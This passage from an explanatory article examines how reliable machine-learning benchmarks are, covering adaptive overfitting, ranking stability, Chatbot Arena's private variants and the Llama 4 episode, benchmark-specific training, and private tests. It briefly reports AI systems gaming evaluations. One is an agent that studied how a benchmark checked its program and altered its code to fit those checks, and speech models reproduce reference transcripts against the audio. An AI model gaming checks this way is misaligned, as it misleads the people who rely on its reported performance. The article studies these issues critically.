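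Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, despite their efforts to match the originals. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found a bias in how the replication had matched image quality. Correcting it left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. Adaptive overfitting could explain some of the rest. If it affected every model equally, it would lower all the scores on a new test without changing their ranking.

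Kaggle provides a cleaner comparison, because it normally splits each competition's test at random into a public and a private part. Contestants see their scores on the public part during the competition, and the private part decides the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues studied 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each, and looked most closely at the 34 that used plain accuracy as the score. In most of these, the average gap between public and private scores was within 2 points, and the public scores were higher about as often as the private ones. Five competitions had larger gaps, but their tests were very small or not split at random.

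There was slightly more overfitting among the top 10% of submissions. In one of the most popular competitions, their public scores were about 1 point too high. Still, even contests with up to 35,000 submissions showed far less overfitting than the voting attack can cause.

Blum and Hardt had suggested a reason for this. People who change course only after a clear improvement on the previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule, even if nobody imposes it. The similarity between models and the size of the test also help. Mania and colleagues calculated that a researcher could score 257,397 models, all fixed in advance, on ImageNet's 50,000 images and still be 95% sure that every score was within a percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Allowing for the similarity between models raises that number about fourfold.

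Many language benchmarks have fewer than the 10,000 examples that Roelofs and colleagues suggest as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting. MMLU meets that standard, but SWE-bench Verified, GPQA Diamond and HumanEval each have 500 questions or fewer, so the Kaggle results are only weak reassurance about those three.

### Hardt's case for rankings

Hardt, who worked on the Ladder and the Kaggle study, argues from this history that models tend to keep the same order from one dataset to another, although their accuracies change even between similar datasets. Writing for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls model rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

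Besides the rebuilt ImageNet test, he cites the fact that model rankings on CIFAR-10 largely agree with those on ImageNet, although CIFAR-10 has only ten classes of image. He also cites ImageNot, a dataset that researchers built from noisy web data to match ImageNet in size but differ from it as much as possible in other ways. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on ImageNot from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

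This is good evidence that ImageNet identified better designs. But every design in the ImageNot experiment learned from the same training data, whereas companies train language models on different data and mostly don't disclose it. A language benchmark therefore ranks finished models, not just their designs, and one model can beat another because its developer chose more relevant data. Hardt makes this point too, and doesn't claim that the stability of the ImageNet era extends to language models.

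### Do rankings of language models hold up?

The evidence so far suggests that model rankings are much less stable across different benchmarks. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) found that benchmarks often give contradictory rankings even when they are meant to test similar skills. The paper measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In a post about the work, Zhang (2026) gives an average τ of 0.52 for 61 models on 24 benchmarks. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks put a pair of models in opposite orders 24% of the time on average.

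Some disagreement is natural, because a model can be better at science and worse at logic. But when the researchers first gave every model the same benchmark-specific training, the average τ rose to 0.76, or 12% disagreement. Unequal preparation seems to explain a good part of the disagreement. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, also agreed more closely once all the models had adapted to the task.

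Rankings also transfer poorly to applied tasks in at least one area. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared model rankings on commonsense benchmarks with the same models' rankings on downstream tasks. Models typically moved six or seven places between the two, and the top three models in each ranking had little overlap. The models included families from 2022 to 2024, so the result may not hold for today's best systems.

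Combining many tasks into one ranking creates a further problem, because adding weak models can change which strong model leads. Suppose only models A and B are ranked, and A beats B on two benchmarks while B beats A on a third. A's average place is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A leads. Now add two weaker models that finish below both on the first two benchmarks but between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth on the third benchmark and its average place becomes 2. B's stays at 1.67, so B now leads, even though neither model's answers have changed. Hardt warns in an essay that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the top contenders in this way.

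The mix of questions also affects scores. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) repeatedly drew sets of 1,000 questions using four recipes. The choice of recipe changed scores and rankings, sometimes reversing the order of two models.

Publishing a score for each task also gives developers more to react to than a single overall score, which sets only one record to beat. Users can weight the tasks as they like, and many more submissions can count as the best at something. Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that publishing scores for many tasks can undo the Ladder's protection. With a fixed number of tasks, the test size needed for reliable results grows in proportion to log k, where k is the number of submissions. If the number of tasks also grows in proportion to log k, the required test size can grow as fast as √k.

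They then adapted the voting attack to language models, using stored answers to four real benchmarks. Each submission was a router, a rule that sends each question to one of two models. The attacker submitted thousands of routers that chose at random, kept those that got good feedback and combined them by majority vote. In one version, the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score. In the other, it revealed a router's score on each task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on at least one.

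The table gives the share of 250 trials in which the final router beat every genuine model on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

| Benchmark | False winners, overall score only | False winners, scores by task |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% |

The final router never came first on the held-out questions. Requiring each improvement to exceed half a point, a rule similar to the Ladder's, cut false winners on HELM Capabilities to 8.4% with the overall score and to 66.8% with scores by task.

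The attack took 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks, and it was designed only to inflate leaderboard scores. A lab trying to build a good model would distort the scores less with the same feedback. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem arises in ordinary development. To find out, researchers would have to trace which comparisons guided later models, and for closed models only the labs have those records.

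## Chatbot Arena: private variants and published winners

For one leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, outside researchers have partly reconstructed how many versions of a model labs tried before publishing one. The site began in 2023 at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one (Willison, 2025, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*). The Arena has no fixed set of questions, so it is not a benchmark in the strict sense, and its questions are hard to memorise. However, a lab can still enter many versions of a model and publish only the winner.

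### From votes to ratings

The Arena calls each comparison a battle. Ranking models by their share of battles won would favour those that happened to meet weak opponents, so the site uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for rating players from the results of pairwise contests. It gives each model i a positive strength π and assumes that

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

The leaderboard shows these strengths on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. With R for the rating, the formula becomes

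P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i) / 400))

A model rated 1300 should therefore beat one rated 1200 with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%. A 17-point lead gives a probability of only 52.4%.

In practice, a program calculates the ratings from the votes by finding the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. If A wins 640 of 1,000 battles against B, the best-fitting gap is 400 × log₁₀(640/360), or about 100 points. If B is also 100 points ahead of C, then A is 200 points ahead of C and has a predicted win rate of 76% against it, even if the two have never been paired.

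This works only if a model's battles are a fair sample of its performance and conditions stay the same over time. If a lab sees several results and publishes the best one, the battles behind that result are not a fair sample.

### Twenty-seven variants before one launch

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and they disclose that the study grew out of Cohere's experience of submitting a model.

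The researchers collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 to find models that labs were testing under code names. They traced 27 private variants to Meta, all from the weeks before it launched its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. The Arena's separate leaderboard for images had another 16 from Meta. They found no private variants from academic labs. They also suspect that the practice is older. A Gemini model from Google took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI overtook it on the 20th, and a different Gemini version regained first place for Google on the 21st.

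In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, the organisation behind the site, disputes the charge of favouritism but not the count of 27. It says that any provider may submit as many private variants as it likes if there is capacity, and that LMArena's policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It adds that it tested nine pre-release models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

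But LMArena also promises that a future policy will "explicitly state" that all providers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy did not make this clear. The evidence therefore supports a weaker charge, that labs made very unequal use of private testing and some may not have known about it. There is no evidence that LMArena refused any lab. The effect on people reading the leaderboard is the same either way, because they may be comparing one lab's best score from 27 attempts with another lab's only attempt.

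### How much the winner gains

Singh and colleagues tested the advantage on the live site. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of a Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling LMArena that they were identical. One scored 1052, with error margins of 21 and 22 points on either side, and the other scored 1069, with margins of 19 and 23. Four other models ranked between them.

LMArena, which gives the lower score as 1054, objects that the two confidence intervals overlap. It is right that the gap is ordinary noise, as the margin of error on the difference is about ±30 points. But with margins this wide, publishing only the better of two identical copies raises the reported score by about 6 points on average. The experiment also shows that a gap of four places on that part of the leaderboard can be noise.

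The researchers then submitted two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both finalists in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1059 (margins of 18 and 23) and 1097 (margins of 29 and 25), with nine models between them. These intervals overlap too, but the 38-point gap is slightly larger than the margin of error on the difference, about ±34. Voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version, although a single pair is weak evidence.

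For larger numbers of variants, Singh and colleagues relied on a simulation. In a summary, they write that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points to the best score, but where they describe the simulation itself, they write that 20 variants add about 50. Both figures cannot be right for the same simulation, and the 100 is probably left over from an earlier draft. LMArena complains that the scores in the "original plot" were simply drawn from bell curves with an arbitrary spread, whereas the later description involves simulated battles. The abstract of the version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, mentions neither figure.

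LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. This is compatible with the 50-point estimate because LMArena's figure counts only the gain from luck. The simulated variants differ in true strength, so the 50 points also include the benefit of finding a version that voters really do prefer.

A rough calculation supports LMArena's number. With 3,000 votes, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, or 6 rating points. The best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high. With 1,000 votes each, the best of 27 would score about 22 points too high. A gain of that size from luck can move a model several places in the ranking, but it is far below 100 points.

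The error from luck also shrinks after a model's release, because new votes aren't inflated by the luck in the earlier ones. If the site pools 3,000 old votes with 3,000 new ones, an 11-point error falls to about 5.5. A real advantage with voters remains, but LMArena sees no problem in that, because it thinks a good benchmark should help labs find their best model. This is a fair defence as long as the version that wins votes is also the one that people want to use and the one that the lab releases.

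### Llama 4

Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025. In its announcement, reproduced in Willison's *Llama 4*, Meta said that "an experimental chat version" of its Maverick model had scored 1417 on the Arena. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that this score placed second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta released a different version of Maverick to the public.

LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the model's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human voters. But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models, and that Meta had put "Experimental"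 in the name.

LMArena also added the released version to the leaderboard. It ranked 35th when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the matter with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In the interview (Patel, *Mark Zuckerberg*), Zuckerberg said that it had been "relatively easy" for Meta's team to tune a version of Maverick that could rank near the top, and that the released model had no such tuning. He added that optimising too much for such leaderboards had led Meta astray, because it had not produced the versions people used most in Meta's own products.

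The released model also ranks well below second place on a separate measure. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking at the time, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The two lists cover different models, so 15th and 35th are not directly comparable.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, went further in a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times. He said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. This suggests the practice extended beyond the Arena, but in the quoted remarks LeCun doesn't name the other benchmarks or say how much their scores changed.

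Zuckerberg admitted that Meta could tune a version for the Arena, so picking the luckiest of 27 variants cannot account for this episode. More votes would not have exposed the problem, because voters did like the experimental model. Its rating may have been quite accurate, but the public could not download that model.

### Training on the voters' questions

Private testing also gives labs data. A lab that serves its own model to the Arena sees every prompt the model receives, so each extra variant brings the lab more prompts. Singh and colleagues report that Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. They estimate that Google's models received 19.2% of all the Arena's data and OpenAI's received 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, received 29.7% combined.

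LMArena says the paper badly undercounts open models, giving them 8.8% when the official figure is 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. The paper's figure of 8.9% covers only models it classes as fully open source. Adding the open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

There is less dispute about how often the site shows each model. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while no model from the startup Reka appeared in more than 3.3%. LMArena confirms that it shows the best models more often and says it does so to give visitors a better experience.

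Old prompts help a lab prepare for new ones because people often ask the same things. Cohere received 7.3% of its December 2024 prompts again, word for word, in January. To find out how much a lab could gain by training on such data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. The copies differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena battles.

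The test was ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o judged each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also ran the copies on MMLU.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a relative gain of 112%, while the MMLU score fell slightly. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result is not reliable evidence about the Arena itself. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate 98.6% with the Arena's. But a test can rank existing models correctly and still exaggerate the effect of training for it. If human voters had agreed with GPT-4o throughout, the gain would have been about 200 rating points, which is hard to believe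 without a live test.

The claimed 112% gain therefore does not carry over to the Arena, but the experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps with Arena-style prompts. It is weaker evidence that the data helps only with those prompts, because a multiple-choice test like MMLU would not show an improvement in writing helpful answers to open questions.

### Retired models

Singh and colleagues also found that the site had almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models in battles, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones.

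Retiring a model can distort the ratings of those that remain if visitors' questions change. Suppose model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% of the time on another. If D is retired before the second kind becomes common, B's rating includes its early wins but not the losses that would have followed. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the order of the whole group. The researchers chose those win rates to illustrate the problem, not to measure its size on the real leaderboard. But the Arena's questions have changed, with English prompts falling from over 80% of the total in April 2023 to nearly 50% by January 2025.

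LMArena did not contest this point and promised to mark retired models clearly.

### What the Arena has changed

LMArena, now called Arena, records changes to its methods in its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In July 2025 it began giving less weight to battles between models that appear often, which reduces the effect of unequal sampling but cannot replace the battles that retired models never had. It also strengthened its filter for repeated prompts, which now removes about 10% of votes. By August it was adjusting ratings in ordinary chat for the style of the answers, which should reduce the reward for formatting like the experimental Maverick's.

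The change most relevant to private variants came on 18 September 2025. If a lab tests a model anonymously and later releases it, Arena now labels its score "preliminary" until enough new votes have come in. The rule is broader than LMArena's original promise, which covered only labs that tested more than 10 models in parallel. It deals well with scores that were high by luck, but it doesn't address models tuned to please voters.

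For early releases, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, now closes the loophole that Meta used. A lab that wants a leaderboard score before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. An earlier version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated in April, let labs choose the standing instructions given to a public model during testing. This option does not appear in the current version.

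Arena has also changed what it measures. Since May 2026 its ratings have included votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary one-to-one chats. Arena found that visitors voting in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had been talking to, and it now corrects for both biases. In June it launched Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer tasks, using signs such as whether users download the resulting files or have to ask again.

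Singh and colleagues had asked for two stronger remedies: publishing every variant's score, and capping the number a lab may test at once, for example at three. Arena has adopted neither. Under its current policy, Arena still lets labs test multiple variants in private and withdraw them before the ratings settle. It reports the results only to the lab, and shares the conversations to help the lab improve its models. The policy doesn't require anyone to disclose how many variants a published model was chosen from.

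## Training for the kind of task a benchmark sets

Training on old Arena prompts prepares a model for new ones, and labs can prepare models for fixed benchmarks in the same way. To raise its GSM8K score, a lab could write and train on 100,000 new word problems of the same length and style, with answers in the format that the scoring program requires. The score would probably rise, but a search of the lab's data for test questions would find nothing, because this is benchmark-specific training and not contamination.

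### From exam-style text to look-alike software

The mildest forms of this training hardly resemble exam preparation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues list several that developers began to disclose in late 2023. The Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP Neo teams added instruction data, meaning requests paired with good responses, to pretraining. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some pretraining text to look more like question answering. The Gemma and Llama 3 teams chose their data mix by checking which mix produced the best benchmark scores.

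Other developers write synthetic questions modelled on a particular benchmark. IFEval, for example, tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a limit on the number of sentences. It has only 25 types of instruction. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of Nemotron-4 340B made training data by combining synthetic prompts with instructions from IFEval's list.

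Labs train models to use software by reinforcement learning in environments. An environment, such as a code repository or an imitation website, comes with tasks and an automatic grader. A benchmark can have the same parts. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment startups for Epoch AI's newsletter, found that customers use the same products for training and benchmarking, though mostly for training. Some environments contain bug-fixing tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified, and one company has offered bounties for environments based on prominent benchmarks.

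In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a large open-weight model, on 1,000 repository tasks in the format of SWE-bench and 700 terminal tasks in the style of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The model tried each task eight times, and hidden checks graded every attempt. An attempt that met 3 of 12 requirements earned 0.25, but one that broke any existing feature of the code earned nothing. Training then made the model more likely to act as it had in the better attempts. None of the 1,700 tasks overlapped with a benchmark task.

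A developer can also tune the harness instead of the model, for instance by rewriting the prompt or adding a tool for searching the kind of repository that the benchmark uses. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) points to agent designs built to maximise SWE-bench scores. A model trained in only one harness may depend on it. *Orchard* (2026) gives the example of Scale-SWE, which has a reported score of 64.0% on SWE-bench Verified but produced only invalid output in any harness other than its own.

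### Cheating or learning?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training for the kind of task a benchmark sets to altitude training. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. The organisers did not ban such training, and other athletes took it up. These facts are a good defence of the athletes, but the results were still a poor guide to who would win at sea level.

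The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy is more critical. In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), he calls training on the test set "a new art form" and writes that teams in labs inevitably build environments close to the benchmarks.

A gain from training can reasonably be counted as ability to the extent that it transfers to a differently built test of the same skill. If training raises a model's score by 20 points on the target benchmark and by 15 on the other test, the model has mostly learned the skill. If the score on the other test rises by only 1 point, most of the improvement is specific to the benchmark. The comparison should be between the gains rather than the final scores, because a low score on the second test may only mean that it is harder.

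The second test also has to differ in more than its questions. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for making software run faster, sets the weaker condition that an improvement should survive when equivalent data replace the benchmark's own. This catches an agent that studied how the benchmark checked its program and changed the code to fit those checks. It would not catch a model that had practised the format, because that model would do well on any new questions in the same format.

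Some gains don't meet even the weaker condition. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) found that top-scoring speech recognition models often reproduced a benchmark's reference transcript when the audio contradicted it. But narrow preparation is not always a fault. *PERFOPT-Bench* acknowledges that tuning a program for one fixed workload can be good engineering if that is the workload its owner runs.

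### A coding model drilled on Python repositories

Shibaev and colleagues, most of them at the software company JetBrains, tested seven public models that other developers had trained on SWE-bench-style tasks. They built three new tests from Django, the project that supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In the first, a model writes a method (a small unit of code) from its description. In the second, it finishes a half-written method, and in the third, it finds and repairs a broken one. They also used LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost compared with the model it was trained from.

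| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Write a method | Finish a method | Repair a method | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
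| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Outside SWE-bench, 18 of the 28 results got worse. The most striking results are in the repair column, where six of the seven models became worse at repairing Django methods even though SWE-bench itself tests code repair.

The table is better evidence that the gains did not transfer than that the training did harm. Each Django test has 359 tasks, so changes of two or three points could be chance. OpenHands LM 32B and SWE-agent-LM-7B sometimes failed to follow the instructions, which may account for some of the largest drops. The models also had to answer in one go, without the tools they had trained with. Still, if a model's skill at fixing Django had really improved by 30 points, some of that improvement should appear without those tools.

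*Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025) also reports that two 32-billion-parameter models became worse at writing tests for code after training in SWE-bench-like environments. This matters because *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) reports that more than 70% of real requests are for software work other than fixing issues.

Mehta and colleagues got a much better result with Kimi K2.7 Code. After training on the 1,700 tasks, the model improved on all six outside benchmarks they tried. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-bench Pro and from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, which tests adding new features to existing software. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, run in a harness the model had not trained with, its score rose from 67.4% to 82.0%. On SWE-Marathon, which tests building complete systems over several hours, it completed 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1. Twenty tasks are too few to prove much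 alone, but the combined gain on the benchmarks released after the training data was collected was statistically significant (p = 0.004).

The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training data of this kind, so they have an interest in the result. All six benchmarks, like the training, have an agent work in a repository or a terminal. The experiment therefore shows transfer to harder tasks and new harnesses, but not to jobs such as finishing a half-written method.

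Gains can carry over between programming languages too. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) describes a model trained mainly on Python. An extra training stage added 6.5 points on the all-Python SWE-bench Verified and 13.3 points on a version in other languages.

Training method may be one reason for the mixed results. Reinforcement learning rewards any approach that works, whereas a model trained on recorded solutions learns to imitate them. DeepSWE-Preview is the only model in the table that improved on most of its tests outside LiveCodeBench, and according to Mehta and colleagues it was trained with reinforcement learning alone. But Kimi K2.7 Code is also far larger than any model in the table, and no experiment here separates the effect of size from that of training method.

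### Giving every model the same preparation

Testing for transfer shows whether one model's training was narrow, but it doesn't provide a way to compare two models when one has been trained more for the task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose fine-tuning all models on the same task-relevant data before testing them, so that they are equally prepared.

They tried this on 56 base models, which are models that have been through pretraining but not post-training, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, about when technical reports began to mention benchmark-specific practices. To compare the groups at equal computing cost, they fitted

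A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is the score, C is the computation used for pretraining, r is the score from random guessing, and c is the point at which models start to beat r. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older models that used the same computation.

The newer models led the older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on similar tasks, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Afterwards the difference between the groups was about half a point on each benchmark and not statistically significant. The older models had caught up because the newer ones gained little from the fine-tuning, apparently having already been trained on such tasks.

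After fine-tuning, models with more pretraining still scored higher, and computation predicted the scores more closely than before. The researchers also recreated the gap themselves by fine-tuning only some copies of the older models. Those copies led the others by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, and the lead disappeared once the others had the same training.

#### The same questions in another format

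Contamination could also explain the newer models' lead. To separate the two explanations, the researchers tested models on ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Models normally take both tests without seeing a list of options, and in that format newer models had no clear lead. When the researchers listed the options, as in MMLU, newer models led by 11 to 12 points on the same questions.

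Conversely, newer models lost their lead on MMLU when the answer options were not listed. If they had memorised MMLU's answers, they should have kept some of that lead. Most of it therefore seems to have come from skill at multiple choice, so it does not meet the transfer criterion for a gain in knowledge.

After the adjustment, newer models' improvement over the best earlier scores for a given amount of computation shrank to about a sixth of its original size. Some newer models did match much larger predecessors, which made them cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B, for example, scored about as well as Llama 2 70B. Similar patterns appeared in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. All of these models are old by now, though, and the result does not show how much of the progress since then would remain after the same adjustment.

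### A maths model drilled on competition problems

Preparing models equally is harder for competition mathematics, because AIME has no official training set and the choice of substitute affects the results. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* describes fine-tuning one small maths model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several collections. The model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

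The paper's alternative needs only one problem with a known answer. It first trains the model on that problem by reinforcement learning. The model then answers the benchmark's questions repeatedly and earns a reward whenever an answer matches its most common answer to that question. This stage uses the test questions but not their answers. In a check, models trained on half of MATH500 did almost as well on the other half.

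They applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math, a family of small maths models, and to versions that other developers had trained further on reasoning problems. In published results for the 7-billion-parameter models, those versions led the base model by 27 points on average. The lead almost disappeared once every model had the same preparation, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a stronger model's answers, kept a consistent advantage.

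Most of the drilled models had therefore learned little that the base model couldn't learn from one solved problem and some ungraded practice. The 27 points still have some value to a user, who gets the drilled model ready to use, but they are poor evidence that it reasons better.

The experiment also only partly tests the transfer criterion, because all its benchmarks use competition-style problems. A founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that maths tasks don't transfer as well to other abilities, but that is one person's impression.

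### What equal preparation does to rankings

In their follow-up, called train-before-test, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned every model separately for each benchmark, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. The closer agreement between rankings described earlier, measured by Kendall's τ, appeared in 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84, so the share of model pairs they ranked in opposite orders fell from about 22% to 8%.

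The benchmark rankings after fine-tuning seem to be alike because of something the models had beforehand, not because of the fine-tuning itself. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each base model predicted ordinary text before any fine-tuning, and found that ranking the models this way agreed well with the later benchmark rankings (an average τ of 0.78).

After equal preparation, a single factor explained 86% of the variation in the models' scores, up from 70%. This factor rose with the computation spent on pretraining, so it partly reflects scale. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so many of the comparisons were between a large model and a small one. Someone choosing between two leading models of similar size would learn less from the agreement among scores.

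The method has practical limits too. It requires access to a model's weights or a fine-tuning service, which some commercial providers do not readily offer. Zhang and colleagues reply that this is the provider's fault, which is fair but does not help anyone compare the models. Fine-tuning also takes computing time, although they argue that fewer benchmarks would be needed if each gave a more general ranking. Many newer benchmarks have no training questions to fine-tune on.

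A more basic objection is that train-before-test measures a model's potential, but most customers use a model as sold. If one model answers a company's questions better today, it may not matter that a rival would catch up after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend using both kinds of test. Their method is most useful to someone who already plans to fine-tune a model.

### Comparing leading models on related benchmarks

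For closed models, outsiders can still compare scores on a popular benchmark with scores on a similar one. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote IFBench to compare with IFEval, using the same kind of task but 58 new types of instruction. In 2025, many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. The researchers concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types of instruction.

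That is probably part of the explanation, but they also chose hard instructions, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Their training experiments are better evidence. Models consistently gained less when they practised with different numbers from those in the test, for example limits of 20 to 40 sentences instead of 1 to 20, than when they practised with the test's own range.

Training on a broader range of instructions transferred well to unfamiliar ones. Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on IFEval's instruction types and 29 new ones, none of them from IFBench. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2%, and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%. By the transfer criterion, it had become better at following precise instructions. But its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat responses, fell from 33.5 to 21.3, perhaps because it now prioritised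 following instructions to the letter over the rest of the request.

A gap between scores on related benchmarks can be misleading. Before Mehta and colleagues trained it, Kimi K2.7 Code scored 67.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 1.4% on Terminal-Bench 3. Version 3 has harder and longer tasks by design, so the gap doesn't by itself show that the model had learned only the older test. After the training, its score rose by 14.6 points on version 2.1 and 10.7 points on version 3, so most of the gain carried over.

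Outsiders rarely have such before-and-after scores for the leading closed models, and Barber and Denain describe the market for training environments as largely hidden. Some developers of open models publish their own checks. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) reports how an open coding model trained for SWE-bench did on newer issues and in other programming languages, and leaves finding training that generalises better to future work.

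## Private held-out tests: what they protect and what they do not

Keeping a test private does little to stop a lab from training for the benchmark's style of task, because the lab can do that without seeing any of the questions. It protects better against other kinds of exposure, though how well depends on what the test's owner withholds and from whom.

### What an owner can withhold

The table runs from the most revealing information a lab could have about a private test to the least.

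| What the lab sees | What it can do | What withholding it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Train on them, solve them or write close imitations | Contamination and closely targeted practice |
| Reference answers | Train on correct solutions without having to find them | The most damaging contamination |
| The model's outputs | Reconstruct questions and study mistakes | Indirect leaks of the questions |
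| Results for each question | Work out answers and find weak spots | Fast adaptive overfitting |
| Total score | Choose between versions and steer the next model | Slow adaptive overfitting and the release feedback loop |

Withholding only the answers protects a test less as models improve. A lab that has the questions can pay experts to solve them, or it can train a model on that model's own most common answers. The second method was enough to improve the small maths models in the previous section.

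A lab can overfit to a private test from repeated total scores alone, so the owner also has to limit how often it tests the lab's models. Most owners publish a few sample tasks to show what the test involves, and a lab can use these as a pattern for thousands of practice tasks.

### Testing a closed model on secret questions

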